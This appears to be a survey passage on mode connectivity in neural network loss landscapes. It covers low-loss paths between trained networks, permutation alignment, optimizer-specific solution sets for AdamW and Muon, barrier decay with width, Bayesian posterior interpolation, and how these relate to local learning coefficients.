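Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined independently trained image classifiers by paths with a single bend. They held the two networks fixed and trained the bend point to lower the loss at random positions along the path. Training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the trained path. On the straight segment between two VGG-16 networks, test error reached 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes. In a plane through three trained networks, each one appeared isolated, but a different plane through two of them contained a low-loss curve. Draxler and colleagues independently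 found such curves at the same time, using AutoNEB. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multidimensional low-loss regions that connect many networks at once.

Frankle and colleagues showed when a straight path with low loss connects copies of one network that separate partway through training, a design that Di Carlo and colleagues later adopted. Copies that separated at initialization were usually not connected in this way, but copies that shared the first 3% of training (for ResNet-20) or 20% (for the larger ResNet-50) were. The function can still change appreciably along such a path while loss and error stay low, as *Flat oceans* (2026) reports from experiments on copies that shared early training.

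For networks that share neither initialization nor training steps, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that if the networks are wide enough, some reordering of B's hidden units very probably makes the straight path to A nearly barrier-free. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) supported this in *Git Re-Basin* with algorithms that find good orderings. For ResNet-20, the barrier fell to zero in very wide networks but not at the standard width.

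*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original demonstration covered only very wide networks with one type of normalization, and that later work extended it to other types and to transformers. It also reports that in ResNet-20 networks 16 times the standard width, moving a tenth of the way from one network toward its reordered partner raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 percentage points. Without reordering, accuracy fell by 0.07 points, and an equal move in a random direction left it almost unchanged. Sampling random directions around a network would therefore probably miss this improvement.

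Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that widening networks can be enough to let them be merged with little loss of accuracy, without first reordering their units. For ResNet-20 at 32 times the standard width, the network halfway between two unaligned networks was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. With reordering, the drop was 5.1 points, but both figures are averages of three merges with a wide spread, so they do not show that reordering does harm.

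The loss barrier came close to zero only after Ito and colleagues rescaled each network's outputs. In their explanation, the halfway network's output at layer k is (1/2)^k times the sum of the two original outputs. After four layers only a sixteenth of the sum is left, so the network usually picks the right class but with too little confidence. In a classifier with a linear last layer, rescaling the outputs is the same as rescaling that layer's weights, so the calibrated path is bent in weight space, although researchers describe it as linear. The effect also depends on training, since it disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay.

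### Solution sets defined by the optimizer

In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask whether a path exists among the solutions that a particular optimizer could produce. They build on earlier results showing that decoupled weight decay of strength p₀ limits where an optimizer can converge. If AdamW converges, no weight exceeds 1/p₀ in absolute value. For Muon, a newer optimizer that evens out the singular values of each update, the limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. An optimizer's solution set consists of the parameter settings that minimize the loss and satisfy its limit.

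For networks with one hidden ReLU layer that can fit their data exactly, each optimizer's solution set is provably connected once the layer is wide enough. For Muon, a width of 4P is enough, where P is the number of ways a hidden unit can be active on some training examples and inactive on the rest. For 100 examples with two inputs each, P is about 200, so the theorem applies to layers with at least about 800 hidden units.

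The proof uses spare units, as in the |x| example. It moves a unit into an empty place by multiplying all of the unit's weights by √(1 − t) and placing a copy of the original weights, multiplied by √t, in the empty place, as t goes from 0 to 1. The two units contribute to the output in the proportions 1 − t and t, so the function never changes, and the weights stay within the limit.

For two different optimizers at large width, the union of their solution sets is connected only if the sets overlap. Stronger weight decay shrinks a set and can eliminate the overlap. Even without overlap, both sets lie within one connected set of zero-loss solutions, so a zero-loss path still connects an AdamW solution to a Muon solution. Part of that path must lie outside both sets.

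In narrow networks, there can be no low-loss path between solutions found by different optimizers. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset of mirror-image pairs of inputs for a network with two hidden units, where each unit must handle one input from every pair. The inputs can be divided between the units in several ways that are not equivalent under reordering of the units. For suitable data and weight decay, the AdamW limit has one division and the Muon limit has another, and every path between them reaches a loss of at least 1/2.

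These theorems identify where an optimizer can stop without showing where it goes during training. For Muon and related optimizers, Zhang and colleagues prove that every setting in the solution set is a possible endpoint of training, but their proof starts training at that setting and shows that it stays there.

### Why a limit on weight size is global

With a weight decay of 0.1, the AdamW limit is a box in which every weight lies between −10 and 10. These bounds would be several hundred times the magnitude of a typical weight in Pythia-1B. Like the prior centered on zero, the box does not depend on where training ended.

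Reordering a network's hidden units does not change the sizes of its weights or the singular values of its weight matrices. A set defined by a limit on either quantity therefore contains every reordered copy of each network in it. Such a limit is useful for studying whether distant solutions belong to the same region, but it does not restrict a measurement to the area around one solution.

### AdamW and Muon in language models

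Zhang and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 language models on five text collections. Before joining two models, they aligned the attention heads, hidden units and internal coordinates. The table gives the range of average loss barriers across the collections for models with about 30 million weights.

| Optimizer | Straight path after alignment | One-bend path after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.04 to 0.06 |
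| Muon | 0.18 to 0.43 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Alignment alone left a clear barrier, and adding a trained bend removed most of it.

The loss also stayed low along a path between an AdamW model and a Muon model of about 50 million weights. The endpoint losses were 3.51 and 3.48, and the highest loss reported between them was 3.55. The stable rank of one weight matrix, which measures how evenly its singular values are spread, rose steadily from 61 to 140 along the path. It changed little on paths between models trained with the same optimizer.

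These results are consistent with optimizer-specific regions, but they do not test the theorem's limits directly. Multiplying a matrix by a constant scales its largest singular value but leaves its stable rank unchanged, so a steady stable rank alone does not show that the largest singular value stayed within bounds. The low-loss path between networks trained with different optimizers shows that the small-width separation need not appear in practice.

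### Paths along spheres of fixed variance

In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) trained two networks from different seeds for each of two kinds of model, and found a path between the networks in each pair. Earlier studies had not found such paths for either kind. One is DDPM, which generates images by removing noise and was trained here on pictures of flowers. The other is NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions.

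Averaging two independent sets of weights with equal variance halves the variance, which makes further training harder. Yao and colleagues therefore build the path in small steps:

1. Move selected layers slightly toward the target network.
2. Rescale each layer to the variance it had in the starting network.
3. Train until the loss falls below a threshold or the allowed number of rounds runs out.
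4. Restore the variance again and record the result as the next point on the path.

They start with a few layers and add others in an order suited to the architecture. Because the average weight in a layer is close to zero, fixing the variance nearly fixes the layer's distance from the origin, so the recorded points lie close to a sphere. For a layer with a million weights and a standard deviation of 0.02, the sphere has a radius of 20. Two independent points on it are about 28 apart, and their midpoint is only about 14 from the origin. This sphere is another global set, since it is centered at zero rather than at a trained network.

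The highest training loss was about 0.03 on the DDPM path and 0.09 on the NanoCLIP path. The highest losses on AutoNEB's paths for the same tasks were 0.17 and 6.69, so AutoNEB can fail to find a low-loss path even when one exists.

The DDPM path stops just short of the target network. Training loss reached 0.038 on a straight segment across the remaining gap, compared with a maximum of 0.034 on the path before it. The complete route therefore connects the two networks at a loss threshold of 0.04 but not at 0.035. Despite the low training loss, test loss reached 0.15 on this path, and networks in the middle generally produced worse images than the endpoints.

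### How quickly barriers shrink with width

Baturin (2026), in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves a bound on the barrier that does not depend on how anyone trained the networks. It covers networks with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases, under three conditions:

- The incoming weights of each hidden unit form a vector of length at most 1.
- The objective includes a penalty on the total size of the output weights.
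- The data loss is convex in the network's output and rises at a limited rate, as cross-entropy does and squared error does not.

Without the limit on incoming weights, enlarging a unit's incoming weights and shrinking its output weight could circumvent the penalty.

Choose a level of the penalized loss above the best value attainable at unlimited width. For networks with m hidden units and n inputs, where n is at least 2, a path joins any two settings below that level without exceeding it by more than a constant times

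m^(−1/(n−1))

once m is large enough. With one input, four hidden units are enough to remove the excess entirely. The construction merges units with similar incoming weights and uses the freed units to build a small reference network. Both endpoints can reach this reference network, which completes the path.

The guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of inputs grows. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many hidden units with four inputs and 512 times as many with ten. For near-optimal networks, Baturin's exponent is −1/(n+1), so the factors become 32 and 2,048. These are upper bounds, so the true barrier may shrink much faster.

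In experiments with one, two or four inputs, Baturin compared 720 pairs of networks with at least 16 hidden units. The better of two curved paths between the networks in each pair never exceeded the chosen level by more than 0.000017, while straight paths exceeded it by 0.0027 to 0.0955.

### Joining the centers of two distributions

A Bayesian neural network has a distribution over its weights and averages the predictions of many networks sampled from it. In *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, Ryum and Kang (2026) trained such networks on CIFAR-10 with an independent Gaussian for each weight. They then linearly interpolated the means and standard deviations between two trained distributions, without reordering units.

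As width increased, the calibrated loss barrier fell for the network at the center of the distribution but stayed large for the averaged predictions. At 32 times the standard width, sampling removed most of the halfway network's accuracy but hardly affected accuracy at the endpoints.

The cause is a weaker signal in the halfway network. Suppose a layer's input is the sum of two unrelated signals of equal strength, one from each original network, and each network's weights respond only to its own signal. The squared length of the input is then twice that of one signal. The averaged weights produce half of each original output, so the squared length of the combined output is half that of one original output. Relative to its input, the layer's squared output is a quarter of its usual value, while the noise from sampling the weights is unchanged. The ratio of squared noise to squared signal would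 therefore rise by a factor of four. Ryum and Kang measured a median factor of 3.9 at 16 times the standard width and 3.8 at 32 times.

Shrinking the standard deviations along the path, to half their original size at the midpoint, lowered the uncalibrated barrier from 1.66 to 0.90 at 16 times the standard width and from 1.59 to 0.72 at 32 times. The centers and both endpoint distributions stayed the same, so the barrier depended strongly on the spread around each center.

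In control runs, that spread was within 0.1% of the spread produced by the prior term in the training objective alone. The prior therefore dominated the draws, and Ryum and Kang do not establish what would happen if the data had more influence on the spread. Their main measurements also cover only three pairs per width.

The same effect could appear in LLC measurements along a path. For cross-entropy, the average loss of the sampled networks is at least as high as the loss of their averaged prediction. If the center's loss stays low while the averaged prediction fails, the LLC estimate from these samples is at least τ times the difference between the averaged prediction's loss and the center's loss. A fixed Gaussian neighborhood could therefore give a high estimate in the middle of a path with almost no loss barrier.

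### Connectivity and local complexity

A zero-loss path can also join two solutions with different LLCs. Consider a linear network with one input, one hidden unit and three outputs, all of which should be zero. Its loss is

L = u² (v₁² + v₂² + v₃²)

At u = 1 and v = (0, 0, 0), the loss is quadratic in the three output weights, so the LLC is 3/2. At u = 0 and v = (1, 0, 0), the loss is quadratic only in u, so the LLC is 1/2. Lowering u to 0 and then raising v₁ to 1 traces a path from the first point to the second, and the loss stays at zero along it.

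Larger linear networks behave similarly. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) proves that the set of exact solutions is connected whenever the matrix to be learned has lower rank than the maximum the network can represent. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) shows that this set typically has many pieces of different dimensions. Weights on lower-dimensional pieces satisfy more constraints, so typical points there have higher LLCs, even though zero-loss paths connect these pieces to the rest of the set.

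Two networks have equal LLCs if they are connected by a path that consists entirely of symmetry moves, such as rescaling two layers. Networks can also have equal LLCs without a path between them. For example, the solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) of uv = 1 both have an LLC of 1/2 but lie in separate pieces of the solution set. Adding a second hidden unit changes the condition to u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ = 1, whose solution set is connected.

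Enlarging the neighborhood does not make the LLC a test of connectivity either. In the three-output example, the coefficient of a ball around u = 1 and v = (0, 0, 0) drops from 3/2 to 1/2 once the radius exceeds 1, because the ball then includes solutions that are more degenerate. The coefficient would drop even if no low-loss path connected the center to those solutions.

A small neighborhood also can't show that two solutions are separate, because it may leave out part of the path between them. Garipov and colleagues connected VGG-16 networks that were 50 apart, so a ball of radius 10 around one network excludes the other and contains only part of the path. Even a wide neighborhood can miss the other network. For a VGG-16 with 14.7 million weights, as in the experiments by Frankle and colleagues, draws from a Gaussian with γ = 100 typically land about 380 from the center before the loss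 is taken into account. Yet the Gaussian's density at a distance of 50 is lower than at the center by a factor of exp(125,000), and almost all draws lie in directions unrelated to that of the other network.

If the loss exceeded the threshold everywhere on the boundary of a region around w*, every path from w* to a network outside the region would cross a barrier, which would prove that the two networks are separated. In a ReLU network with nonzero weights in two adjacent layers, no ball around w* meets this condition for a threshold at or above L(w*), because rescaling the two layers can move the weights out of any ball without changing the loss.
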